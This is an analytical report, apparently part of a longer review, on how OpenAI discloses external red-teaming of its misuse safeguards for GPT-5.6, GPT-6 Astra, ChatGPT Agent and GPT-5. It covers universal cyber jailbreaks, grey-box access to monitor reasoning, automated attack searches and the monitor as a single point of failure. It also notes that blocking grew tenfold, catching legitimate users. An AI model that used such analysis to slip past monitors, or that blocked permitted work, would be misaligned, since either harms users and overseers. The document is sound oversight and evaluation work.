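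### Universal jailbreaks in every round

The testers had grey-box access: they could read the monitor's written reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and see the classifiers' labels in real time. OpenAI says UK AISI often developed its jailbreaks within hours. Some let the model complete long agentic tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also appeared not to reduce its performance on public benchmarks of offensive hacking.

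This result is more serious than the one for GPT-5.5. The published finding for that model was a single universal jailbreak, which might have depended on one faulty component. Finding more universal jailbreaks after each set of improvements suggests that OpenAI's fixes were narrow or that the safeguards had many weaknesses.

OpenAI does not give the number of rounds or jailbreaks, the hours testers spent, or the dates. It also does not say whether it exempted the testers from account bans. All the jailbreaks it mentions concern cybersecurity, so readers cannot tell whether UK AISI tried and failed to break the biological safeguards in these rounds or did not try.

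As in 2025, privileged access probably made the jailbreaks faster to find, but an attacker could use a finished jailbreak without that access if the jailbreak also worked on the public product.

OpenAI says that, as of launch, it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. This is a weaker claim than the one it makes in the same card about the findings of four private organisations, which is roughly that it had fixed them. The difference in wording may be accidental, but it leaves open whether some of UK AISI's jailbreaks still worked on release day.

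UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. Readers have this forecast only through OpenAI, but a company has little reason to invent a prediction that its own safeguards will fail again. The record also supports it. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance of another success after *k* successes in *k* attempts, for someone with no other information about the odds:

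chance of success in the next round = (*k* + 1) / (*k* + 2)

That is 80% after three rounds and about 86% after five. The rule treats all the rounds as alike, but they differed because OpenAI was improving the safeguards while the testers were learning more about them.

### The best attack from 700,000 GPU hours

OpenAI also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 years of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip. Its methods included optimisation, reinforcement learning and searches that use extra computation during the attack.

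OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. To solve a task, the attacker had to evade all the safeguards across hundreds of interactions between the model and its software tools.

| Condition | Share of CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, against the early safeguards | 10.0% |
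| With the jailbreak, after further mitigations | 0% |

The jailbreak hardly impaired the model, so the safeguards caused nearly all of the drop from 83% to 10%. The mitigations then stopped the remaining 10%.

The 0% score is good evidence that the mitigations work against this jailbreak. It does not measure how well the safeguards resist new attacks, because OpenAI already had the jailbreak when it designed the mitigations. The score would be 0% whether OpenAI had removed the underlying weakness or only trained a classifier to recognise this example.

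Suppose a determined attacker could find any of a hundred universal jailbreaks, and fixing one also blocks ten close variants among them. A test of the known jailbreak would then show a 0% success rate, but 89 others would still work. If the attacker is equally likely to come across any of the hundred, the expected time to find a working one rises by only about 12%.

To measure resistance to new attacks, testers must attack the system again after the changes and record how much effort the next success takes. OpenAI could have repeated its search against the strengthened safeguards and published the best score. It may have repeated the search privately, since it promised to continue automated red-teaming throughout deployment, but it reports only the result for the old attack. UK AISI made new attacks on a changed system in its later rounds and succeeded each time.

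UK AISI found its jailbreaks in hours, while OpenAI's automated search used 700,000 hours, but their results may not be comparable. OpenAI's best automated attack solved only 10% of tasks against the early safeguards, while UK AISI's jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's capabilities. However, OpenAI's attack also preserved those capabilities when blocking was off, and OpenAI does not say whether blocking was on when UK AISI ran its benchmarks. Some of UK AISI's jailbreaks did allow long tasks, so they presumably evaded the monitors for long stretches, but OpenAI gives no success rate to compare with the 10%.

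### The preview card, the July card and the August update

OpenAI described GPT-5.6's safeguards three times in six weeks. It published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when, at the US government's request, it began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. The full card followed on 9 July, and a shorter update on 6 August covered new versions of Sol and Luna.

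| | Preview card, 26 June | Full card, 9 July | Update, 6 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the models | A small group of trusted partners | The public | ChatGPT users |
| UK AISI's tests of the misuse safeguards | None reported | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | None reported |
| Statement that OpenAI retests jailbreaks | In the opening summary | In the opening summary | None |
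| High-risk cyber content that the monitoring system caught, on difficult examples | 81.6% | 80.6% | No figure |
| OpenAI's judgement of the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview | Sufficient for general availability | Same safeguards kept |

The first two cards report identical figures for the automated search, so OpenAI had reduced its own attack's success rate to 0% by 26 June. If UK AISI found any of its jailbreaks after that date, they defeated safeguards that had already held that rate to 0%. The preview card doesn't mention UK AISI, but the institute may already have been testing when the card was published. The card also omits results from the private organisations, which had been testing since 3 June.

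In the opening summary of both cards, OpenAI writes that when someone reports jailbreaks, "we reproduce, mitigate and retest for them so that gaps are addressed". In its account of UK AISI's work, OpenAI mentions reproducing and mitigating the jailbreaks but reports no retest of them by its own staff or the institute.

The two passages can both be true. The summary describes OpenAI's general practice, and "we" most naturally means the company itself, which may well have checked every fix. UK AISI probably also retried its old jailbreaks in each new round. But OpenAI does not report whether those jailbreaks failed, and UK AISI had no later round before launch in which to check the fixes for the last ones. Someone who reads only the summary could believe that OpenAI had closed the gaps, when UK AISI expected to find more like them.

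The July summary lists the six most important things to know about the models' safety. The list omits that UK AISI, a government team, had broken the cyber safeguards in every round, which OpenAI reports on page 77. OpenAI writes in the summary that experts and external testers "used a diverse set of approaches to find gaps", without saying what they found.

One of the six points was new in July and may reflect the outside testing, although OpenAI does not say so. In it, OpenAI announced a more conservative approach while it strengthened the system against adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defences. Sol's cyber safeguards now blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Users could retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

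The tenfold increase is hard to interpret because it could include many harmless requests. OpenAI acknowledged that the change would inconvenience some legitimate users. It also found that the reasoning model in its monitoring system performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5, so the extra blocking probably came more from stricter rules or new classifiers than from better judgement about individual conversations.

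In July, OpenAI promised to do more testing of GPT-5.6 with UK AISI. On 3 August, it added prompt injection results to the web edition of the card but left the paragraph about the institute's jailbreaks unchanged. Three days later, OpenAI introduced the new versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT with the same safeguards. It gave new scores for the models' trained refusals and referred readers to the July card for the rest. Sol's refusal score rose from 0.981 to 0.999 on examples from real cyber traffic and fell from 0.998 to 0.982 on synthetic examples, but these scores don't show whether UK AISI's jailbreaks still worked.

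### Activation classifiers

The main technical addition to the GPT-5.6 safeguards was a set of activation classifiers for Sol and Terra. Like Anthropic's linear probe for Claude, they monitor the model's internal activations for patterns that suggest it is about to produce harmful content. If they find one, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks or resumes the answer.

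This approach may catch disguised requests that a classifier reading only the text might miss. The model has to understand a request to answer it well, so the request's meaning may still be detectable in the activations.

However, an activation classifier in this system can only trigger a check. If a jailbreak also gets past the check, the answer continues, no matter how suspicious the activations were. OpenAI reserves the pausing system for higher-risk uses and publishes no separate figures for it. It also does not say whether the activation classifiers were running when UK AISI developed its jailbreaks, or which layers those jailbreaks defeated.

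OpenAI trains and tunes the activation classifiers separately for each model, because activation patterns differ between models. The August version of Sol presumably needed its own adjustments, so "the same set of safeguards" may mean the same design rather than identical classifiers. OpenAI published no new measurements of the monitoring system for that version.

### OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-5.6

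OpenAI accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. It says it aims to make finding one take "considerable time and effort". It also argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its protections put barriers all along the chain. An attacker has to get past the model's refusals, the monitors and the systems that look for suspicious accounts, and then carry out the attack.

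The argument that monitoring will catch a long chain of prohibited exchanges is strong when the attacker has no universal jailbreak. OpenAI expects that serious hacking would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. On difficult examples, its monitoring system missed 19.4% of the high-risk cyber content. If it missed content at random, the chance that it would miss ten prohibited exchanges in a row would be about one in 13 million.

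A universal jailbreak undermines this calculation because the outcomes of the exchanges are no longer independent. A method that got past the monitor once will probably do so again. This is why OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that work on a single task. But UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, and some kept working throughout long tasks.

OpenAI also writes that if every exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the length of the task. That is right if each failure forces the attacker to start again, for instance because OpenAI closes the account. If the attacker can retry the exchange that failed, the effort rises only in proportion to the task's length. Even this part of the argument therefore depends on account enforcement.

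OpenAI looks for suspicious accounts with automated systems that check for harmful patterns across several conversations, which could catch someone whose individual requests look innocent. But a jailbreak that gets past the monitors also removes some of the evidence OpenAI would use to find the account. The July card has no figures for how many misusers the company catches or how quickly. As with GPT-5.5, OpenAI would have to act within hours to interrupt a skilled attacker.

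Rapid response has a similar limit, because it does less against jailbreaks that attackers keep private, unless monitoring exposes them. OpenAI has a team that deals with new jailbreaks, and it keeps searching for them after release. This can limit the damage from published jailbreaks, although OpenAI does not report its response times.

UK AISI's jailbreaks supported long tasks in vulnerability discovery and exploit development, much the same work that OpenAI reserves for verified customers. Checking customers' identities offers little protection against someone who can use a jailbreak to get that help from an ordinary account.

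OpenAI's strongest argument rests on the limits of the models' abilities, which a jailbreak cannot extend. In the company's tests, Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits, but they could not carry out a complete autonomous attack on a well-protected target. OpenAI's worst scenarios are a break-in to industrial control systems, an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. Defenders could also use the models to find and repair weaknesses before more capable attackers arrived.

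However, OpenAI also designed the safeguards to stop moderately skilled people and small groups from attacking large numbers of poorly protected targets. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 improved significantly in abilities that could help with such attacks. UK AISI's jailbreaks matter most for these attacks because carrying them out takes breadth and persistence more than exceptional skill.

UK AISI's finding suggests that OpenAI had not achieved its aim of making universal jailbreaks slow to discover, at least for experts with grey-box access. The case for release therefore depends more on detection and response, for which OpenAI published the fewest figures. The finding does not establish that the release was a mistake, since an ordinary attacker would have less help and the models had real limits. OpenAI says its internal safeguards report contains further details and informed the decision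 to release, but does not explain how UK AISI's result affected that decision.

### Astra and the earlier jailbreaks

OpenAI could no longer rely on its model's limited capability when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, because Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In one of OpenAI's supervised tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack on the browser's official stable release.

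OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. Part of the evidence comes from regression testing, in which OpenAI retries old jailbreaks on the new system. The previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no "qualifying exploit outcomes" on ExploitBench, a benchmark built from 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Systematic variations on earlier attacks also produced no successful exploits.

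These results are encouraging because the safeguards were blocking an ability that Astra certainly had, as shown by its 100% score on ExploitBench in OpenAI's capability tests. Testing variations is also more informative than repeating the original attacks, since it can reveal that a fix was too narrow.

OpenAI does not name UK AISI in its account of these tests. The institute had reported its GPT-5.6 jailbreaks to the company, so they are probably among the "previously reported" attacks, but OpenAI does not confirm this. It also does not define a "qualifying" outcome. ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate steps towards an exploit, so a jailbreak might have produced some useful help without meeting the standard. An old jailbreak can also fail on a new model just because the model responds differently, even if the underlying weakness remains in another form.

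The system resisted the old attacks, but OpenAI's search for new techniques found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI implemented mitigations and says it continues to test them, but it does not report how well they work.

One measured part of the automated search used an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours. This figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its newer attackers, including a model called GPT-Red, find more for the same amount of computing. The figure therefore does not mean that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6.

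### What a 91.5% refusal rate measures

OpenAI also put together a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and measured how often each model refused to give unsafe help. It switched off the monitors and other production safeguards, so the results measure only the models' own refusals.

| Model | Refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
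| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |

Astra failed about a fifth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 is well within the margin of error. This fits with UK AISI's continued success against GPT-5.6, although the institute was attacking the whole system.

The comparison favours Astra, however. OpenAI explains that the attacking models that wrote the prompts were told to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so it expected those earlier models to do badly. On severe biological prompts, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% in OpenAI's usual test but refused only 10.3% in the jailbreak set. If two models were equally robust but had different weaknesses, attacks designed for the older one would still make the newer one look stronger.

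Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, so it is less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise a familiar style of attack. The prompts are still biased towards the older models' weaknesses, and OpenAI does not give separate scores for the two halves.

A rate of 91.5% also leaves room for a persistent attacker to succeed. If each attack had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attacks would have roughly a 60% chance of producing at least one success, which the monitors would then have to catch. OpenAI ran another test in which attackers could adapt over several turns, and a model passed only if it withstood every attempt. Astra again did better than its predecessors, against attackers quite different from those in its training. This test is more relevant to UK AISI's testing, though the attackers were still OpenAI's.

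However, Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on a separate test of cyber conversations from real traffic, with an average safety score of 0.970 against 0.983. It scored higher in the most realistic agentic test, 0.997 against 0.985. Astra is probably more robust than GPT-5.6 overall, but these scores do not measure how long an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak for the complete system.

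OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter refusal setting for accounts that look risky. Under this setting, the model declines most dual-use cyber requests it would normally accept. This could help against an attacker who triggers many flags while developing a jailbreak, because the model would become less helpful before OpenAI decided on a ban. The setting would not affect someone who moves to a new account with a finished jailbreak.

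### Outside results for Astra

The Astra card reports outside tests of the model's safeguards and behaviour. OpenAI does not name the four private red teams that looked for jailbreaks.

| Tester | What it tested | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Refusal of harmful biological requests | 82.9% refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Four unnamed private organisations | Jailbreaks of the misuse safeguards | None that met OpenAI's criteria |
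| Gray Swan | Malicious instructions hidden in content that an agent reads | 8.5% estimated attack success within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| UK AISI | The model's own misbehaviour, and how well overseers could follow its reasoning | No result on misuse safeguards |
| Apollo Research | Strategic deception and sabotage by the model | No result on misuse safeguards |

SecureBio's result is the most specific outside evidence about misuse. It shows a clear improvement, though Astra allowed slightly fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol (95.3%, down from 99%). But the test measures how the system responds to a set of requests, and OpenAI does not describe it as a search for jailbreaks. It also covers only biology, whereas UK AISI's jailbreaks were for hacking.

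Gray Swan's figures concern hijacking, so they give no indication of whether a user could get the model to attack somebody else.

So the card's only outside source on cyber jailbreaks is the four private organisations. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to enable behaviour that the policy prohibits and preserve the model's ability to do the relevant work. The testers could see which stages of the safeguards blocked their attempts. OpenAI does not mention giving them the monitor's written reasoning, which it had given to GPT-5.6's testers, or say how many hours they worked. OpenAI's own red team, which had privileged access to the model's reasoning and to internal policies, did find new jailbreaks. The difference in results could come from access, effort or the standard for counting a jailbreak.

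UK AISI has the best record of any outside team at breaking OpenAI's cyber safeguards, but it has no published result on those of Astra, the first OpenAI model at the Critical level. Lack of access doesn't explain this, because UK AISI had access to Astra before release. It may have concentrated on the model's own behaviour after models from several companies broke into real systems during tests. It had limited time for at least part of its work, and it may have attacked the safeguards without finishing in time for the card.

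On 22 September, OpenAI added two cheaper models to the card, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated their cyber capability High and gave them the safeguards described in the GPT-5.6 card. The models' own refusals are stronger, at 79.8% and 87.5% on the cyber jailbreak set, and OpenAI may have improved the monitors since July. But the card's section on their safeguards includes no outside test of whether UK AISI's methods, or new ones, would still bypass them.

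## Private red teams: what developers report of contracted testing

OpenAI has had a series of private teams attack its safeguards, most recently four unnamed organisations that looked for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra. In the summer of 2025, the company published the number of testers, their hours and their findings in some detail. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, it left out most of these figures and made broader claims about the fixes.

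### Sixteen experts and 179 submissions

Before releasing ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI brought in 16 members of its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts. Each had a doctorate relevant to biosafety and had taken part in the company's earlier biosafety red-teaming. They used a pre-release version of the web interface, with the model's refusal training and early versions of the monitors in place. Each expert chose a rubric based on a possible route to a biological weapon and tried to get the highest-scoring answers they could.

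The experts sent OpenAI 110 submissions that they judged unsafe, each containing one or more conversations and a completed rubric. They also sent 69 that they considered safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the model seemed too cautious. Of the 179 submissions, 16 had rubrics that exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds.

The experts submitted only the conversations they found notable, and OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts failed or how many hours they took, so the 9% figure doesn't show how often the safeguards failed. OpenAI also doesn't publish the thresholds, so readers can't tell how much dangerous detail a submission could contain and still fall below them.

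OpenAI dealt with all 16 submissions before release. It either patched the problem, through changes to moderation or the product, or decided after a manual review that its policy allowed the content. It does not say how many submissions had each outcome, so readers can't tell how many gaps the experts found in the safeguards, or how many answers the experts considered dangerous but OpenAI allowed, which the product could still give after release.

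These submissions exceeded thresholds that OpenAI had set, though allowing some of the content may still have been right, since textbook facts can earn points on a rubric. The company acknowledges in the same card that its policy may conflict with experts' assessments of dual-use biology, which could let some high-risk content through. It considered this risk small because the policy favors refusal. It does not report whether the experts agreed with its decisions on their submissions.

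After the campaign, OpenAI made a test set from the experts' prompts and used it to test the models without their monitors. The release candidate of ChatGPT Agent responded safely to 87.9% of the prompts, and OpenAI later reported 92.1% for gpt-5-thinking. The newer model did better on these prompts, but the experts had not designed them to exploit its weaknesses.

A vendor also recruited contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology to play novice attackers. They took 60-minute quizzes on making two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT Agent. With it, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for one agent and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for the other. This is good evidence against a large benefit within an hour. But OpenAI also cites the results as a reason not to worry much about users who collect dangerous information piece by piece over several sessions. A one-hour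 quiz cannot simulate the attacker in the company's own threat model, who probes for weeks or months.

### FAR.AI's warning about the monitor

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking ChatGPT Agent. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of the safeguards but not all. UK AISI, which had more access and several rounds of testing, found seven universal attacks. FAR.AI's shorter search is probably part of the reason it didn't find a complete bypass.

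More importantly, FAR.AI warned that the safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools that the monitoring could be a single point of failure.

In OpenAI's tests, the model alone failed on 12.1% of the expert red teamers' prompts, and the main monitor missed 16.2% of the content it should have caught in a different set of hard examples. If the two failed independently at those rates, about 2% of dangerous requests would get past both. If an attacker had learned to fool the monitor every time, about 12% would get through, six times as many. The real rates would differ, but the example shows how much protection can be lost when one component fails.

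The assessment was favourable in other respects. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning is more robust than one that sees only the final answer, because it can take the agent's intent into account. FAR.AI also concluded that ChatGPT Agent "appeared more resilient" to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly. OpenAI does not name those models or give their results. The comparison suggests that ChatGPT Agent resisted these jailbreaks better than some competitors or predecessors, but it does not show that the safeguards were strong enough for the agent's abilities.

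### How the 16 submissions became 16 vulnerabilities

The day after the launch, VentureBeat published an article about the red-teaming, drawing heavily on OpenAI's card. The article said OpenAI had "identified and resolved 16 critical vulnerabilities" before launch. The card reports 16 submissions above a threshold, some of which OpenAI may have ruled acceptable, and does not call them critical. By leaving out that some of the content may have been allowed, VentureBeat made the danger sound greater and the repair more complete.

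VentureBeat also credited the repairs to OpenAI's "rapid remediation protocol" and said the protocol patches vulnerabilities within hours. OpenAI describes the protocol as a way to handle problems that emerge after launch, and does not promise in the card to patch them within hours.

The article also mixed up separate tests. It attributed FAR.AI's 40 hours of testing to the 16 experts, whom it called security researchers. It first credited the seven universal attacks to those experts too, but later correctly credited them to UK AISI. It called FAR.AI's assessment "openly critical" and reported the warning about a single point of failure, but left out the favourable comparison. A reader of only this article would think that a single team had found everything in 40 hours and that OpenAI had fixed it all.

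### Three contracted tests of GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5 card has the most detailed figures on contracted tests of biological safeguards.

| Testers | Effort | What they reported | OpenAI's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 contractors with biology doctorates | About 380 hours over 10 days | 46 potential jailbreaks | Three gave specific, actionable information, which the monitor would have blocked |
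| Participants on Gray Swan's platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 jailbreaks | In a review of 60 examples, the monitor would have blocked 58, and two were grading errors |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | Several partial vulnerabilities and one potential attack past the monitoring, with much poorer answers | Work on some of the weaknesses, continuing after release |

The 19 contractors spent about eight hours per report, but about 127 hours per report that OpenAI thought would be useful in practice. The second figure is more relevant to the risk, but it depends on OpenAI's judgement of what is useful. The claim that the monitor "would have" blocked the three reports also needs explaining, because a prototype of the monitoring system was running during the tests. OpenAI may have checked the conversations later with an improved version, but it doesn't say so.

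Gray Swan's result is encouraging, but OpenAI reviewed only ten examples from each of six groups of similar jailbreaks. Even if OpenAI chose those examples at random, about a dozen of the 277 jailbreaks could have evaded the monitor without any of them appearing in the review.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports that over 400 external testers spent more than 5,000 hours testing the model. This total covers subjects as different as planning violent attacks and hijacking agents, and the card specifies only about 460 hours of biological testing. CyberScoop quoted the card's sentence about the total with a figure of 9,000 hours, so OpenAI probably revised the number after publication.

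FAR.AI gave its own account of the GPT-5 test in an autumn 2025 newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. It agreed that the safeguards were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3. But it wrote that it had "managed to fully bypass all real-time safeguards", and that OpenAI had mitigated the vulnerability before deployment.

OpenAI gives a much milder description in the card, where it says FAR.AI found no jailbreak that evaded every layer and still produced high-quality answers. The newsletter doesn't mention the quality of the answers, so both accounts could be accurate if FAR.AI's bypass was the attack that produced much poorer ones. FAR.AI might also have found a better attack after OpenAI wrote its summary.

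The two organisations also describe the repairs differently. FAR.AI reports that OpenAI dealt with the bypass before release, but does not report testing the fix itself. OpenAI writes that it was acting on "some" of FAR.AI's findings and would strengthen the system after deployment. It refers readers to a section on remaining risks for any vulnerabilities it had not addressed. That section discusses only general problems, not FAR.AI's specific findings, so readers can't tell which weaknesses remained at release.

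OpenAI also disclosed that its work against agent hijacking was unfinished. Two outside groups reported 47 findings, and OpenAI considered ten of them notable. It made some changes before release and planned others to address the remaining risks.

FAR.AI also wrote in the newsletter that it had found critical vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4's safeguards and worked with Anthropic to mitigate them. Anthropic had not named its outside partners in its own account of the results.

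### GPT-5.5: "verified" and "high-severity"

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes separate sets of contracted campaigns on biology and cybersecurity, but does not give the testers' names, number, hours or findings. It acknowledges that experts who kept attacking could get the model itself to fail on biological requests, and says that its monitor identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. It concludes that, in both fields, the final launch configuration blocked the verified, high-severity jailbreaks "from these campaigns".

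"Verified" presumably means that OpenAI or someone working for it confirmed that a reported jailbreak worked. Some check is necessary because testers do report false alarms, but a strict one can exclude real weaknesses. A jailbreak that works one time in ten would fail three attempts in a row 73% of the time, and an attacker could keep trying. OpenAI does not explain how it verified the reports or how many it rejected.

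"High-severity" could exclude even more. Only 16 of the 179 submissions for ChatGPT Agent exceeded OpenAI's thresholds, and three of the contractors' 46 reports on GPT-5 seemed useful to the company. If the proportions were similar for GPT-5.5, the statement covers a small part of what the testers reported. Less severe jailbreaks may still have worked at launch, and an attacker might combine several partial answers.

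OpenAI could have used the same wording about ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. That wording would have been true whether the company had patched two of the 16 submissions or all of them, because any it ruled acceptable would no longer count as high-severity jailbreaks.

The claim also covers only attacks from these campaigns, and therefore not UK AISI's universal jailbreak.

OpenAI's claim still has some value because it concerns the launch configuration. The company also says the cyber campaigns helped confirm that later configurations were more resistant to earlier jailbreak strategies. This suggests the outside teams took part in at least some retesting, although OpenAI does not say who ran the final check.

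### How OpenAI sorted the findings on GPT-5.6

Four private organisations, which OpenAI does not name, began attacking GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, 36 days before the general release. OpenAI gave them an API connection designed to behave like the product and, as with UK AISI, let them see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels.

OpenAI was mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, and sorted the reported attacks in two steps. An attack first had to produce prohibited content on several examples. OpenAI called this check a first-pass heuristic and used separate criteria for biology and cybersecurity. It then tried the attack on longer tests, such as CyberGym and ExploitBench, to see whether the jailbroken model could still do extended work with tools. It gave top priority to blocking attacks that could support such work.

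This order makes sense for cybersecurity, where a serious attack takes many exchanges, but both of the long tests OpenAI names are about hacking, and it doesn't describe an equivalent for biology. The sorting also affects what OpenAI's main claim means, that "all findings from this testing were mitigated before launch". If a "finding" is anything the testers reported, the claim is very broad. If it is only an attack that passed the first step, the claim leaves out jailbreaks that worked on a single request.

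"Mitigated" is also weaker than "blocked", the word OpenAI used for GPT-5.5, because a mitigation may only make an attack less reliable. OpenAI gives before-and-after success rates for the best attack from its own automated search, but none for the private organisations' attacks. It says it improved the safeguards in response to their findings throughout the testing period. The organisations may well have retried old attacks on newer versions, but OpenAI reports no results from such retests.

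In the July card, "launch" most naturally means the public release, and OpenAI wrote at the start of the limited preview that testing was continuing. Some of the preview's trusted partners may therefore have used the models before OpenAI had dealt with every finding, though a few selected customers posed less risk than the public would have.

At most, OpenAI's claim covers what these four teams found, and UK AISI broke the safeguards in every round of its own tests.

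### Pay, confidentiality and repeat business

All these testers depended on OpenAI for access, and many of them for payment. OpenAI described its terms for outside assessors in a November 2025 post. The post distinguishes assessing models from red-teaming safeguards, so the terms may not apply to every team discussed here, but they are the best public guide to how OpenAI contracts with outside testers.

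OpenAI offers to compensate all its assessors with direct payment, subsidised use of its models or both, though some decline. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but a tester hoping for another contract may still want to please the developer.

A developer hires a red team to find holes, and has little reason to rehire one that never finds any. It also benefits from hearing about a jailbreak privately before an attacker uses it. A red team therefore has good reason to search hard, and perhaps to exaggerate the severity of what it finds, so being paid by the developer doesn't obviously make it too lenient. The pressure to please the customer probably has more effect on public statements, such as an overall verdict on the product or a decision to stay silent about a fix that didn't work.

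FAR.AI's experience is somewhat reassuring. OpenAI published FAR.AI's warning about ChatGPT Agent and reported twice as many hours of FAR.AI testing for GPT-5. FAR.AI also has other funding. It announced in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that it had raised over $30 million, and it lists several philanthropic funders. UK AISI is also a listed funder, so the two testers are not completely independent of each other. In the same newsletter, FAR.AI asked for donations towards more red-teaming, which gave it a reason to present the GPT-5 bypass as dramatically as it could.

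Confidentiality is a clearer constraint on assessors than pay. OpenAI approves publications in advance, and one of its published contract excerpts also makes the assessor's work product and the terms of the agreement confidential. An assessor bound by these terms could not freely correct a system card that described its findings too favorably, or tell readers what it had agreed to.

Another, less restrictive excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work without OpenAI's approval if the results come from a publicly available version of the technology. Under those terms, a tester could attack the product again after release and report whether the safeguards held. FAR.AI publishes comparisons of several developers' models under its own name in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

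OpenAI makes a reasonable case for hiring the same teams repeatedly. The GPT-5.6 card argues that returning testers already know OpenAI's policies, models and safeguards, and that many of them improve their techniques over time. An inexperienced team with only five weeks might spend much of that time learning which requests the policy prohibits.

But if a developer trains its classifiers on the same teams' attacks release after release, those teams may find less because the safeguards have adapted to their methods. A newcomer with a different approach could still get through. Without the names of the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 testers, readers can't tell how much the teams changed between releases.

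OpenAI may already have some evidence on how much red-teaming experience helps. About half of the 19 contractors who attacked GPT-5 had substantial experience red-teaming OpenAI's earlier models through the API, and the company chose the others for their backgrounds in computational biology. OpenAI does not report in the GPT-5 card which group found the three most useful jailbreaks. The contractors also shared their discoveries in a common chat channel, so it might be hard to credit either group.

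## Results that testers publish themselves

Some testers also publish results under their own names, so readers can consult an account that no developer wrote. UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, without naming the systems it tested. In July 2026, FAR.AI, which had attacked ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 before their release, launched a public leaderboard of safeguards that names every product. FAR.AI had far less access to these products than UK AISI had to the systems in its report, and tested them only with attacks it had fixed in advance.

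### A universal jailbreak for every system

After two years of testing, UK AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had attacked. The jailbreaks reliably extracted prohibited answers that were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This comparison measures only relative accuracy, and the institute cautions that a model's compliance does not show that its answers are correct or that a novice could use them.

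The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the finding more softly, saying every system was vulnerable to "some form of bypass". That phrase could describe a trick that works once, so it understates what the institute found.

The Trends Report covers models released up to October 2025. UK AISI had studied more than 30 systems by then, in work that ranged from chemistry to emotional dependence, but it doesn't say how many systems' safeguards it attacked. Its perfect record of finding universal jailbreaks may have ended since. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* relays Anthropic's statement that thousands of hours of red-teaming, including UK AISI's, had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. But the institute's testers had partly succeeded within hours and were still working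 when the model came out.

UK AISI also measured how much harder safeguards had become to break by testing two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known attack, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI credits this kind of progress to extra layers of safeguards, including real-time monitoring, and to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

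If each time comes from a single search, luck could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. If both systems had the same constant chance of being broken in each minute of work, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about once in 43 cases.

A bigger problem is that the two systems are anonymous. If the same company made both, the increase from minutes to hours measures that company's progress, but if different companies made them, it may largely measure the difference between a company that invests in safeguards and one that doesn't. UK AISI found that this difference can be large even among recent releases. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some systems, while others took specialists many hours to break.

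Without names, readers also cannot look up the two system cards to see whether the developers disclosed the jailbreaks, fixed them or described the safeguards as strong, and customers cannot avoid the weaker product. UK AISI says it wanted to show trends rather than compare particular models or developers. Companies give the institute access voluntarily and might also be less willing to do so if it published a ranking.

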